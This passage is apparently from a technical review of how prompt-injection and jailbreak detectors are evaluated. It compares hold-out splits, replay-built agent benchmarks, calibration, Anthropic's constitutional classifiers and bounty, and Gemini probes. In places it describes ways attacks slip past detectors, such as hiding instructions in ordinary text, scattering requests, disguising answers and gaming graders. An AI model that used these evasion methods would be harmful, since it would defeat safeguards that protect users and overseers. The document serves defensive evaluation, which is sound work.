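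BIPIA provides some support for this explanation. It includes a few benign samples in the same format as its injections, and Fomin's probe had an AUC of only 0.655 on it. A stronger version of Narendra's test would add benign emails, web pages and tool outputs in the same formats as the attacks.

### Weak results behind a high average

Developers of commercial detectors sometimes run similar checks. Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *Gate AI*, evaluate their company's detector on 12,111 samples from 16 public datasets. Their main result, an F1 of 97.4% at a false-positive rate of 1%, comes from random folds, so the detector trained on samples from every dataset in the test.

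That F1 should be compared with 84.4%, the F1 of a detector that flags everything. The baseline is this high because about 73% of the samples are attacks, going by the figures in the paper. Goehausen and Sousa also ran a version that kept near-duplicates in the same fold, but they treated it as a check on leakage and used the random folds for the main result.

Another of their checks cannot detect leakage. They shuffled the correct labels, compared the detector's existing predictions with the shuffled labels, and took the chance-level score as evidence against leakage. But those predictions would match shuffled labels only by chance, whether or not there was leakage. To test for leakage this way, they would have had to retrain the detector on the shuffled labels.

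Goehausen and Sousa also held out one dataset at a time. Their chart shows how far each result was from the average of the held-out results, so it identifies the hardest datasets but doesn't directly show the drop from the random folds. The detector did especially badly on ilion-bench, which they attribute to the benchmark's role-playing structure. Unfamiliarity can't be the only reason, because F1 on ilion-bench was only 74.6% in the main test, where the training data included other samples from the same benchmark.

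The choice of test can also change which detector performs best. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* compares detectors based on word patterns, meaning, and structural signs of an attack, such as text that imitates a system prompt. Detectors based on transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models, did best on familiar data and in the main test on unfamiliar data. But a simple word-based model remained competitive on difficult benign prompts that resemble injections. Adding the structural signs gave small improvements in some tests. A company that uses a random split to choose a detector could therefore pick the wrong one for its traffic.

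In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) looked for weak results within individual attack families. They tested four detectors, all of which use a model's internal activity, on four language models and twelve jailbreak families. One detector, MTK, compares each prompt with 800 benign and 800 malicious reference prompts. The malicious ones are harmful requests from three public collections, so the jailbreak techniques are new to MTK, although some of the underlying requests may not be.

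Thresholds set on curated prompts often produced too many false positives on real ones. Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold to flag 5% of prompts from Dolly, a collection of written instructions. On Llama-2, the same threshold flagged 23.6% of benign prompts in ToxicChat and 20.0% in WildChat, which both come from real users. Setting the threshold on real prompts controlled false positives better, but it showed that recall was low for some attack families despite a high AUC.

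Another problem with SAA, one of the twelve families, was that its published prompts all shared the same harmful request, with an optimised string of text added. A detector that reacted to the topic could catch the whole family without recognising the technique. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore built 850 new attacks, each with a different request, and also tested the requests without the added strings. This separates the effect of the topic from that of the technique. They didn't optimise the strings again for the new requests, so some of the attacks may no longer work on a model.

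They also changed the reference prompts to see how this affected detection of each family. Detection of one family could improve while detection of others got worse, so adding examples of a new attack can do harm. Fomin similarly found that accuracy on LLMail-Inject improved after related datasets were removed. Developers who add a family to the training data should therefore retest the old ones.

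The table compares the designs. The studies use different measures and data, so the scores don't rank the detectors.

| Study | Design | What was held out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fomin | Probes, 18 datasets | Random fifth of the samples | AUC 0.996 on Llama-3.1-8B |
| Fomin | Same probes and data | One dataset | AUC 0.912 on Llama-3.1-8B |
| Fomin | Same probes and data | One category | Accuracy on harmful requests fell from 71.1% to 44.6%; little change for jailbreaks and indirect injections |
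| Nayan and colleagues | Graphs of related questions, four families | One attack family, with benign prompts from a shared pool | Recall 99.98%, no false positives |
| Narendra | Probes on four guard models | One attack source and one benign source | Balanced accuracy 0.77–0.84 for direct attacks, 0.91–0.92 for indirect |
| Goehausen and Sousa | Vendor's test, 16 datasets | Random fifth of the samples | F1 97.4% at 1% false positives |
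| Goehausen and Sousa | Same detector and data | One dataset | ilion-bench far below the average |
| *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* | Several types of detector | Test data unlike the training data | Best detector changed with the test |
| Tehabsim and colleagues | Four internal detectors, twelve families | Jailbreak techniques and real users' prompts | High AUC but low recall for some families; MTK's false positives rose from a 5% target to 23.6% on ToxicChat with Llama-2 |

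## Tests of released detectors on unfamiliar inputs

In most of the hold-out experiments, researchers trained the detectors themselves, so they could choose what to leave out. A company that downloads a finished detector can't do this, often doesn't know what the training data contained, and usually has to rely on published benchmark scores. Liu cites a 2025 comparison of nine open-source detectors that rated PIGuard effective against indirect injections after testing it on emails and tables from BIPIA. Liu tested whether such a result helps predict how the detector will perform inside an agent.

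### Making test data by replay

Liu first needed tool outputs that were certain to be benign. AgentDojo includes the correct sequence of tool calls for every task. Liu ran these calls in the simulated environment, with no language model and no attacks, and saved each output exactly as an agent would receive it. This gave 339 benign outputs from 97 tasks in office work, travel, banking and messaging.

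To make injected outputs, Liu placed an attack in every spot where AgentDojo allows one, ran the same calls again, and compared the results with the clean run. Liu labelled the outputs that had changed as injected and the rest as benign. Liu had first tried searching each output for the attack text, but the search missed every copy of one attack template because AgentDojo writes its outputs in YAML, which breaks long text across lines. Those outputs were therefore labelled benign, and a detector that caught them would have appeared to be raising false alarms.

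The main AgentDojo test has 432 injected outputs and 585 benign ones. Liu built a second test from τ-bench, which simulates customer-service agents for a retailer and an airline and, unlike AgentDojo, formats its outputs as JSON. Replaying τ-bench's tasks gave 1,533 benign outputs. Because τ-bench has no attacks, Liu inserted 62 attack instructions from InjecAgent into product names, which an outside seller could write in a real online marketplace. The third test used 1,200 benign and 2,435 injected inputs from BIPIA.

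Liu ran fifteen released detectors on all three tests, and the table shows seven of them. The false-alarm columns use each detector's default threshold, and the recall columns use a threshold that flags 1% of the benign inputs in that test.

| Detector | False alarms, AgentDojo | False alarms, τ-bench | Recall, AgentDojo | Recall, τ-bench | Recall, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
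| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 46.2% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| PromptGuard 2 (larger) | 0.6% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 4.4% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 66.9% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

### Do rankings carry over?

Liu compared the rankings with Kendall's rank correlation, which is also written τ but has nothing to do with τ-bench. It considers every pair of detectors and asks whether the same one is ahead on both benchmarks. If $C$ pairs agree, $D$ pairs disagree and there are no ties, then

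$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{C+D}.$$

A value of 1 means both benchmarks rank the detectors identically, −1 means they rank them in opposite order, and 0 means one ranking doesn't help predict the other.

Fifteen detectors make 105 pairs. When ranked by recall, 53 pairs have the same order on BIPIA and AgentDojo and 52 have the opposite order, so the correlation is 0.01. Choosing the detector from a pair with higher recall on BIPIA is therefore about as good as choosing at random for AgentDojo. On AgentDojo and τ-bench, 67 pairs have the same order and 38 have the opposite order, so the correlation is 0.28. If those two rankings were unrelated, a correlation at least that far from zero would occur about 17% of the time, so fifteen detectors are too few to tell a weak relationship from none.

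False-positive rates carried over much better. The two agent benchmarks rank 83 pairs of detectors in the same order and 15 in the opposite order, with 7 tied, which gives a rank correlation of 0.67 after adjusting for ties. This figure is probably a little less certain than it looks, because the fifteen detectors include several versions of the same products.

A detector's false-alarm rate on ordinary prose didn't predict its rate on tool outputs. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but about a third of AgentDojo's benign outputs and two thirds of τ-bench's. Qualifire Sentinel had the opposite pattern, flagging 18.2% of a mixture of web pages, emails and software documentation but less than 1% of the outputs from either agent benchmark.

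### From false alarms to blocked tasks

Liu counted a task as blocked if the detector flagged any of its benign outputs. ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% of AgentDojo outputs and blocked 69.1% of tasks. The first PromptGuard flagged a similar share of outputs, 31.9%, but blocked 53.6% of tasks because its false alarms were more concentrated in the same tasks. Blocked tasks therefore have to be counted directly, not estimated from the share of outputs flagged. This count may overstate the damage, since an agent can sometimes finish a task without the flagged output.

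False alarms accumulate over the outputs of a long task, as they do over the segments of a long web page. If a detector has a false-positive rate of 1% and its errors are independent, it would block about 40% of harmless tasks with 50 outputs.

Jacob and colleagues tested detectors at a false-positive rate of only 0.1% because model providers have to screen so much ordinary chat. Their benchmark mixes chat, which they treat as free of injections, with requests from applications. At that rate, their detector caught 65.3% of attacks, while PromptGuard, the best earlier detector they tested, caught 9.4%. Suppose again that 100 of 100,000 inputs are attacks. Each detector would raise about 100 false alarms, so about 40% of their detector's alarms would be actual attacks, compared with 9% of PromptGuard's.

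That comparison favours the new detector, because Jacob and colleagues trained it, but not PromptGuard, on their benchmark's training set. The test used different source datasets and linking phrases, but many of the attacks followed the same templates.

Developers sometimes try to reduce false alarms by training detectors on benign prompts that look like attacks. Shire and Kim found that this nearly eliminated false alarms on test prompts written in a similar way. But the false-positive rate on security-related prompts from public collections stayed far above their 10% target, and adding more of the same examples didn't help. They did not test whether training on prompts from those collections would work.

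### The PIGuard case

PIGuard had the highest recall of the fifteen detectors on BIPIA but ranked thirteenth on AgentDojo. Liu could look for the reason because PIGuard's developers published its training data. That data included 1,116 BIPIA inputs, which were whole emails, tables and code answers, some with an attack inserted and some without.

BIPIA divides its attack instructions into a training half and a test half. PIGuard's developers respected this split: their data contained 65 of the 75 text attacks in the training half and none from the test half. But it also contained 31% of BIPIA's clean emails, and attacks from both halves are inserted into the same kinds of document. Liu's figure of 95.1% comes from test-half attacks only, and including the training half raised it to just 97.9%, so memorised attacks explain little of the score. Having seen many BIPIA documents with and without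 inserted instructions probably helped PIGuard much more.

At its default threshold, PIGuard caught 73.1% of the AgentDojo attacks but also flagged 20.0% of the benign outputs. It caught only 2.1% of the attacks when false alarms were limited to 1%, because some benign outputs scored so high that the stricter threshold excluded nearly all the attacks too. PIGuard didn't have this problem on BIPIA, where it flagged only 0.2% of benign inputs at the default threshold.

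The format of the outputs caused many of the false alarms. When Liu removed the names of the YAML fields and kept only their contents, PIGuard's false-positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, with almost no change in recall. This is an easy improvement for anyone already using the detector, but it didn't make PIGuard useful on AgentDojo, because recall at a 1% false-positive rate rose only to 3.0%.

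Liu also tested whether training on an attack's text helped PIGuard catch it in new surroundings. PIGuard's training data included 53 of the 62 InjecAgent attacks, but as short prompts and not inside tool outputs. In the τ-bench test, where all 62 appeared in product names, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs with attacks it had trained on and 55.8% of those with attacks it hadn't, so training on the text gave it no visible advantage. Only nine of the attacks were new to PIGuard, so the comparison could easily miss a small advantage, but a large one should have been noticeable.

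Tests that hold out only attack families don't measure how well a detector handles unfamiliar kinds of input. If a developer held out one family of BIPIA attacks at a time but left BIPIA's emails and tables in the training data, recall could stay high in every run. The developer still wouldn't know whether the detector could catch familiar attacks in new kinds of documents. A better test would hold out the input format as well, for example by training on emails and web pages and testing on both benign and injected JSON tool outputs. If the detector missed attacks it had been trained on when they appeared in the new format, collecting more attack families would be unlikely to help.

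### High recall without overlap

Horizon-Labs performed best on both agent benchmarks. Its developers published the script that assembles its training data from public datasets, five of which contain injections planted in documents or tool responses. Liu searched these five and found no AgentDojo templates and no attacks from InjecAgent or BIPIA. Liu attributes the detector's performance to training on inputs with the same general form as the agent benchmarks, even though the attacks were different.

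The other detectors only partly support this explanation. Sheltron was also trained on agent inputs, according to its documentation, but it caught just 20.1% of the AgentDojo attacks. PromptGuard 2's documentation mentions no such training, yet it did reasonably well on both agent benchmarks. Agent-style training data probably helps, but it seems neither necessary nor sufficient. The detectors also differ in age, size and underlying model, so a firmer test would be to train two copies of one model on the same attacks, changing only the form of the inputs.

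Liu gave two small general language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the user's request along with each tool output and asked whether the output tried to make the assistant do something else. At a 1% false-positive rate, they caught between 54% and 78% of the attacks on the agent benchmarks. This was fewer than Horizon-Labs or Wolf Defender caught, even though a general model might seem less dependent on the form of its training data, especially when given the user's request. Llama's training data ended six months before AgentDojo came out, so Llama can't have memorised that benchmark.

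Llama's recall on AgentDojo was 55.3%, but the 95% interval runs from 26.6% to 75.2%. With 585 benign outputs, a 1% false-positive rate allows only about six false positives, so a few unusual outputs can change the threshold substantially. Results also depend on how the question is worded, and Liu used only one wording. Fomin tried four prompts for a judging model on a different collection, and recall on indirect injections ranged from 11% to 93%. The prompt with the highest recall also flagged 18.9% of benign inputs.

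### Attacks that detectors score as safe

Some systems use a detector's score as a measure of confidence. They block inputs with high scores, let those with low scores through, and send the rest to a person or a slower check. This works only if the attacks the detector misses get scores in the middle. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested whether they do, using ProtectAI v2 and both sizes of PromptGuard 2.

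Biswas set each threshold to flag 1% of the benign prompts in Deepset, a collection of direct injections and ordinary prompts. He then used the same thresholds on jailbreaks and on two kinds of injection in BIPIA emails and tables. One kind inserted harmful content, such as a scam. The other, which Biswas calls hijacks, changed how the model answered, for example by making it reply in code or in another language.

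The share of attacks that the detectors missed varied widely. The larger PromptGuard 2 missed 1% of jailbreaks but 69% of hijacks. ProtectAI v2 also missed 69% of hijacks, and the smaller PromptGuard 2 missed 97% of them.

Biswas measured confidence in the misses by averaging $1-p$ over the missed attacks, where $p$ is the detector's estimated probability of an attack. This average was between 0.99 and 1.00 in every test with at least ten misses. A missed attack by definition scores below the threshold, and the thresholds were between 0.004 and 0.028, so the average couldn't have fallen below 0.97 for any detector. Biswas acknowledges this and points out that most misses were well below the threshold, with average scores of about 0.001 to 0.007. A rule that sent scores between 0.2 and 0.8 for review would have caught none of the misses.

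Calibration error, a common check on a detector's confidence, can be low even when the detector scores attacks far too low. It groups inputs by score and compares the average score in each group with the share of inputs that are attacks. For the larger PromptGuard 2 on harmful BIPIA injections, the error was 0.062, which looks good. But only 60 of the 838 inputs were attacks, so a detector that gave every input a score of zero would have an error of 0.072. On the attacks alone, PromptGuard 2's scores averaged 0.907 below the correct value of 1.

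Resetting the threshold didn't make the detectors reliable. At the threshold where ProtectAI v2 flagged 1% of Deepset's benign prompts, it flagged 40% of the benign BIPIA documents. When Biswas raised the threshold until it flagged only 1% of those documents, it missed 98% of the harmful injections and 99% of the hijacks. Its AUC on hijacks was 0.42, slightly worse than guessing, so no threshold would have worked well. The larger PromptGuard 2 missed 68% of the harmful injections and 96% of the hijacks at the same false-positive rate.

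Across both kinds of injection, recall was about 1% for ProtectAI v2 and 12% for the larger PromptGuard 2. Liu measured 0.7% and 10.4% on BIPIA with a somewhat different selection of attacks. The two studies' results differ more for the smaller PromptGuard 2, which caught none of Biswas's hijacks at a 1% false-positive rate but 31.7% of Liu's attacks. Liu's test also included attacks on code, which may explain some of the difference.

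Biswas also tested the effect of surrounding text directly. ProtectAI v2 gave a set of harmlessly worded hijack instructions an average score of 0.523 alone and 0.070 inside a document. The extra length didn't cause the drop, since the instructions scored 0.600 with 600 characters of meaningless padding around them but 0.007 with the same amount of coherent text. This is good evidence that ordinary surrounding text can hide an attack from a detector. PromptGuard 2 scored these instructions near zero in any surroundings, apparently because nothing in their wording was harmful.

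Biswas ran the injections on two small language models, which followed 41% and 43% of them. The injections that the detectors missed succeeded about as often as the ones they caught, so the misses weren't just injections that would have failed anyway. However, all the indirect injections came from BIPIA, and Biswas always put them at the end of the document, so other sources or positions could give different results.

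### When the detector and the test define attacks differently

Some low scores come from a disagreement about what the detector should catch. Biswas left out BIPIA attacks that are just ordinary requests, such as one for a book recommendation, because a detector is arguably right to treat them as harmless. Liu kept attacks that ask for an unrelated task, and these were the hardest to detect. PIGuard caught 93% of them, the next best detector caught 39%, and no other approach in Liu's breakdown by attack type caught more than 20%. An ordinary request is an injection if a stranger put it in an email, but a detector that sees only the text may be unable to tell that it didn't come from the user.

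In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) collected 600 queries designed to make a model reveal its system prompt and tested them on DataSentinel, a prompt-injection detector. It caught 38.3%. Yang and colleagues explain that DataSentinel looks for text that diverts a model from its task, whereas many of these queries ask the model to repeat what it has already read. They reported no false-positive rate for this test, so it isn't clear how many ordinary questions DataSentinel would flag at the same setting. The result still shows that a company can't assume any injection detector will protect its system prompts.

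Fomin's test of ProtectAI v2 shows a similar mismatch. The detector caught none of the plain harmful requests and 8% of the indirect injections, with a false-positive rate of 4.2%. Missing 92% of the indirect injections is a failure at its intended task, whereas the harmful requests contained no injection for it to detect.

### How Meta tested PromptGuard 2

To test PromptGuard 2 on unfamiliar inputs, Chennabasappa and colleagues built a private set of jailbreaks and benign prompts from datasets they hadn't used to train it. The smaller version of the detector caught 88.7% of the English jailbreaks at a 1% false-positive rate, about nine percentage points fewer than the larger one. They published no scores for other companies' detectors on this set because they had chosen the data to be unfamiliar to PromptGuard specifically. Another detector might have trained on some of the same datasets,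 which would make a comparison unfair.

Outsiders can't check how unfamiliar the data in a private test was. The results also compare PromptGuard 2 only with its predecessor.

Chennabasappa and colleagues compared detectors using recorded AgentDojo runs from ten language models. They set each detector's threshold so that false alarms reduced the agents' task performance by 3%, then measured how many attacks still succeeded. Like Liu's count of blocked tasks, this method accounts for how false alarms affect users. In a separate test of Meta's defences, the larger PromptGuard 2 reduced the share of successful attacks from 17.6% to 7.5%, while task completion fell only from 47.7% to 47.0%. Chennabasappa and colleagues caution that these runs covered a narrow class of attacks and that PromptGuard alone might not be enough against more varied ones.

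In Liu's tests, PromptGuard 2 almost never flagged a benign tool output, whereas the first version flagged 31.9% of those from AgentDojo. The larger PromptGuard 2 model caught 69.4% of attacks made from three AgentDojo templates and 78.8% of those made from five others, but only 10.4% of attacks from BIPIA. Meta had narrowed PromptGuard 2 to explicit jailbreak techniques after finding that the first version's broader aim caused too many false alarms. Many BIPIA attacks contain no such technique, so the narrower aim probably explains many of the misses as well as the low false-positive rate.

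### What a benchmark score tells a buyer

A company shouldn't expect Liu's exact figures to hold for its own agent. AgentDojo and τ-bench return tidy records from invented databases, while real agents also read cluttered web pages and long documents. Formatting alone can change the results. For example, removing markup from software documentation cut PIGuard's false-positive rate from 24.6% to 5.6%. Liu also chose where to put the attacks in τ-bench, and putting them elsewhere, such as in customer reviews, might have favoured other detectors.

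The recall figures are probably too high as well, because Liu used static attacks and set the thresholds on the test data. Only PIGuard and Horizon-Labs had published enough training data for Liu to audit. Any of the other thirteen detectors could score high because its training data included or resembled the test data, and outsiders would not know.

Even so, false-positive rates on tool outputs are useful for ruling out detectors. They were fairly consistent across two quite different agent benchmarks, and they don't depend on which attacks the tester chose. A company with a similar agent would need a good reason to choose a detector that blocked 60% of harmless AgentDojo tasks.

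High recall is harder to interpret. It is most informative when the benchmark's inputs resemble the company's own and the detector's developers didn't train on them. BIPIA's inputs resemble those of a company whose assistant reads emails, but PIGuard's developers trained on them, so its score there is less informative. Good results on several unrelated benchmarks are more reassuring. Horizon-Labs, Wolf Defender and both sizes of PromptGuard 2 caught more than half the attacks on both agent benchmarks with few false alarms.

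The company can also repeat the replay with its own agent. It can save the tool outputs from routine tasks, check that they are benign, and count how many tasks each detector would block. Confirming a very low false-positive rate takes a lot of data. If a detector raised no false alarms on 3,000 independent benign outputs, the company could be 95% confident only that the rate was below about 0.1%. To estimate recall, the company can plant attacks in the fields that outsiders control and compare the outputs with those from the clean run, as Liu did.

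A small difference in recall on one benchmark shouldn't decide which detector to use. Wolf Defender and Prismor were 1.6 points apart on AgentDojo, but on τ-bench Wolf Defender caught 90.8% of the attacks and Prismor 15.2%.

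## Detectors developed with feedback from use

A company that downloads a finished detector must accept its weaknesses until the developers release a new version. Companies that run their own chatbots can pay people to attack a detector before release, measure how many of their users it blocks, and retrain it after someone gets past it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, have published detailed accounts of such work. Their detectors are meant mainly to catch dangerous content, so a request for help with a chemical weapon counts as an attack even if it involves no trick.

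### Training data from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's detectors for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The developers start with a "constitution", a written list of harmful and harmless topics. The chemical-weapons version lists buying restricted chemicals as harmful and explaining school chemistry as harmless. A language model not trained to refuse requests generates questions and answers about each topic. The developers automatically translate, paraphrase and disguise these texts, and use a model to generate more attacks from descriptions of known jailbreak techniques. They also add benign text from contractors.

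If a new danger emerges, the developers can add it to the list and generate examples without waiting for attackers to supply them. New techniques are harder to cover because the generator works from techniques the developers already know.

One classifier reads the user's request, and another reads the answer as the main model writes it and can stop it partway. Sharma and colleagues tested both on 5,681 jailbreaks made with techniques absent from the training data. The classifier that reads answers did better on these than on familiar attacks. One reason they give is that only the requests were unfamiliar, because an answer about a restricted chemical can look much the same whichever technique produced it. A test that holds out attack families may therefore be easy for a detector that reads answers.

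### Thousands of hours of human attacks

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets answers to nearly all the questions in a dangerous field. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. None of their 113 reports answered all ten target questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot.

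Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version that covered only chemical weapons. In a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, it raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 refusals. It also required 23.7% more computation. The success rate of jailbreaks in automated tests fell from 86% to below 5%. However, the bounty participants never attacked this version, so the evidence from human attackers and the small increase in refusals come from different systems.

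The participants found problems that a fixed test set would probably have missed. An implementation error let up to 128 more tokens (word fragments) through after the classifier had flagged an answer. In many of the best-scoring reports, participants exploited the automated grader, either by rewording questions until they looked harmless or by getting very long answers that earned points for their length.

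Willison was disappointed that the contest asked for a universal jailbreak, since a method that works on only some of the questions would also reveal gaps. Sharma and colleagues chose this standard because they were worried about novices who need help with every step of a long project. In their simplified model, a novice completes a step 95% of the time with a full answer and 50% of the time with a half-detailed one. If the detectors reduce 40% of answers to half detail, the chance of completing a step is

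$$0.6\times0.95+0.4\times0.5=0.77.$$

Over 50 steps, the novice's chance of finishing is about 36,000 times lower than with an unprotected model. Over five steps it is only about three times lower, so Willison's objection is stronger for short projects. The calculation also assumes that steps are independent and that a novice can't recover from a mistake.

Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* later reported that a bug bounty on the system had produced one universal jailbreak.

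### The second generation

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei, et al., 2026) describes two kinds of attack that got past the older design. Some attackers scattered the pieces of a harmful request through harmless text. Others had the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the request. More training examples might not have solved the second problem, because the classifier that checked answers wasn't given the request. The developers replaced the request classifier with one that checks the request and answer together, and dropped the separate answer classifier.

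Such attacks also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on a set of difficult science questions, but it scored 49% and 32.3% under two attacks that scattered the request and disguised the answer in a way that did not depend on the request. The gap between the two attack scores suggests that attackers could find versions that reduce accuracy less.

Running a large classifier on all traffic takes a lot of compute, so the newest system first uses a linear probe on Claude's activations. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines both scores. The table compares four designs. An attack is high-risk if it got answers to at least six of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

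| Design | High-risk attacks | Red-teaming queries | Refusals on live traffic | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
| One classifier for both | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The rate of high-risk attacks fell from about 19 per million queries with the oldest design to 5 with the newest, but the newest design's rate is based on only one successful attack, which is very little evidence. If the two designs were equally robust and successes were independent, a result at least this favourable to the newest design would occur about 15% of the time. Anthropic also changed half the questions, the rewards and the protected model between the tests. The evidence for the reduction in cost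 is much stronger.

Cunningham and colleagues report a refusal rate of 0.05% for the newest system, down from the 0.38% reported in 2025. The new design explains little of that drop, because the older design refused only 0.073% in their own comparison. For the two designs without a cascade, they set thresholds to flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations, and both flagged less than that on live traffic. The public chat log therefore gave too high an estimate of the refusal rate for these systems, whereas thresholds set on curated prompts led to far too many false alarms in Tehabsim and colleagues' tests.

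No bounty participant found a universal jailbreak for the two-classifier cascade, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The newest system also withstood an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks in the bounty, but that is weak evidence of how it would do against such experts.

Cunningham and colleagues also used Anthropic's red-teaming data to compare probes with other classifiers, testing them on about 7,000 exchanges from people whose attacks were not in the training data. This split was unusually careful, because a detector couldn't score well just by recognising the habits of people in the training data.

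### What broke the Gemini probes

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes that look for requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts and conversations, then tested them on inputs that differed in ways they expected in real use. Each column in the table except the last gives the share of attacks missed.

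| Detector | Short | Very long | Several messages | Known jailbreaks | Rewritten as stories | False alarms, very long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple linear probe | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 47.6% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 3.3% | 35.5% | 1.2% |
| Selected new probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 1.2% |
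| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 0.7% |

The older probes did poorly on long prompts. The simple probe averages its scores over all the tokens, and a 100-token request makes up about 0.01% of a 900,000-token prompt. The attention probe gives some tokens more weight but had nearly the same problem. One probe that relied only on the highest-scoring tokens caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of long benign prompts. The selected probe averages over ten neighbouring tokens at a time and uses the highest result. It nearly matched the attention probe trained on long prompts, and avoided a 22-fold increase in training cost.

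The selected probe missed about a quarter of attacks spread over several messages, even though its training data included attacks of this kind, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain every failure. It also missed 42.5% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. The paper calls this test adaptive red-teaming, but the published set came from a single rewrite of each attack with no feedback from the detector, so a persistent attacker could probably evade the probe more often.

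Kramár and colleagues used live traffic, with personal information removed, only as benign text. They took the training samples from one Google product and the test samples from another, which is a good way to hold out a benign source. Cybersecurity experts curated the short attacks, and the other attacks were synthetic or altered versions of short ones. The results helped Google put probes into its public Gemini products, but they don't measure what share of real attacks those probes catch.

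### Why a split can't measure adaptive attacks

*The Attacker Moves Second* reports that adaptive attackers defeated many defences that had scored well on static tests. No split of past data can measure this weakness, because all the attacks in it predate the detector.

Splitting the data by date doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a company trains a new detector on attacks from January to June and tests it on attacks from July. The July attackers may have adapted to the detector that was running at the time, but they never had a chance to probe the new one.

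Even simple persistence makes average recall misleading. If a detector has recall $R$ and an attacker makes $k$ independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is

$$1-R^k.$$

If a detector has a recall of 0.99 and an attacker makes 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets past it is 63%. Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker who learns from each refusal could succeed sooner. To measure this, people or programs have to attack the finished detector, and if they fail, that shows only that those attackers didn't succeed in the time they had.

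### Rapid response to a new family

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers prepare to fix jailbreaks quickly instead of trying to stop every one in advance. Once someone spots a successful attack, a language model summarises the trick and writes up to 1,000 variants that apply it to other harmful requests. The developers retrain the detector on these variants and on benign prompts, then reset the threshold to keep refusals at their previous level.

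Peng and colleagues tested this on six jailbreak families. Given one example of each, the best method reduced the success rate of attacks of the same kind by 99.6%, and that of altered versions, such as attacks that used a different code to hide the request, by 93.6%. The average success rate over both tests was 12% without generated variants of the examples and about 1.3% with 1,000 attempts at generating variants per family.

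The altered attacks came from the six families in the training data, so the experiment didn't test a new family. It measured how quickly a detector learns a family, whereas leave-one-family-out testing measures how well it detects a family without any examples. Developers can combine the two by holding out a family, adding back one example, then five, then 25, and measuring recall each time on variants from separate templates. If recall rises steeply after the first example, good monitoring may be enough.

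A taxonomy of attacks helps developers maintain a detector. When a new attack arrives, annotators decide whether it is a variant of a known family or the start of a new one, and record the date. The developers then generate variants of the attack, retrain the detector, and test it on unseen variants, every older family and benign text. Sharma and colleagues also recommend checking each new version for weaknesses that the old one didn't have.

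A fix stops more attacks the sooner it arrives. Suppose a new attack family brings 50 attacks a day and the detector catches a quarter of them before it is fixed. About 110 attacks get through if the fix takes three days, and about 1,100 if it takes 30. Peng and colleagues warn that fixing detectors after attacks appear may be inadequate where a single harmful answer could cause serious damage.

Anthropic's later work supports the idea only in part. Sharma and colleagues adapted their classifiers when they noticed weaknesses during development, and they list rapid response as a useful addition. But when they retrained a language model itself on successful attacks, the improvement didn't reliably carry over, for example from ordinary text to code. The disguised answers in the 2026 study also led Anthropic to change what the detector reads, a change that new examples alone could not have made.

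### Attacks missing from the logs

Anthropic measured the newest system's 0.05% refusal rate in December 2025 by running it on live traffic as a shadow deployment, in which a system scores inputs without blocking them. At that rate, the system flagged about 50 of every 100,000 inputs. The published rate doesn't show how many attacks the system missed or how many flags were false alarms. If 100 of every 100,000 inputs were attacks, the system caught at most half of them, but if only five were, at least 45 of the 50 flags were false alarms.

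Finding the missed attacks is slow. If 10 are hidden among 99,000 inputs that the detector passed, a reviewer who reads 1,000 of those inputs at random has about a 10% chance of seeing at least one. Reading only inputs with borderline scores might not help, because most of the attacks missed in Biswas's tests scored close to zero.

A second detector can help estimate how many attacks go undetected. If one detector finds 60 confirmed attacks and another finds 50, with 40 in common, the estimated total is $60\times50/40$, or 75. Together they found 70, so about five are missing. This calculation assumes that the detectors make independent mistakes. If both tend to miss the same attacks, the true number is higher. Cunningham and colleagues found that two ordinary classifiers' scores agreed with each other more than a probe's scores agreed with an ordinary classifier's, so a probe would be a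 sensible second detector.

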